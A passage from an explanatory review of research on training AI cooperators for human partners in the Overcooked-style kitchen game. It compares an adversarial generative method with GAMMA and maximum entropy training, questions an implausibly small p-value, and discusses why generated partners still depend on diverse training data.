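Forty people played with the resulting cooperator and five other agents in two kitchens. In the harder kitchen, where soups could contain onions or tomatoes, the adversarial method scored 38 per cent higher than GAMMA. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or maximum entropy training. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to all three being close to the best possible score. The statistical significance of the 38 per cent gain is less certain than it appears, because one of the published p-values is around $10^{-180}$, which is implausibly small for 40 people playing one game with each agent. The test may have treated time steps, or something else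 more numerous than games, as independent observations.

This approach still needs diverse partners, because a generative model can produce only variations on what it has seen. If every recorded cook makes onion soup, sampling more values of $z$ is unlikely to produce one who prefers tomatoes. Chaudhary and colleagues trained their model on games between agents from maximum entropy training, since GAMMA had worked best with that population. The method therefore still used a diversity bonus, but to train the agents whose games the model learned from. Recordings of people would supply habits that no self-play run finds, but the model needs many games, and Chaudhary and colleagues warn that with too few it may memorise them.

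Generated partners and varied layouts could also be combined, since a decoder trained on games from many kitchens might produce partners for new ones. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) extends generative partners to tasks where agents lose sight of each other. Its cooperator uses a second network to estimate where the partner is and what it is doing.
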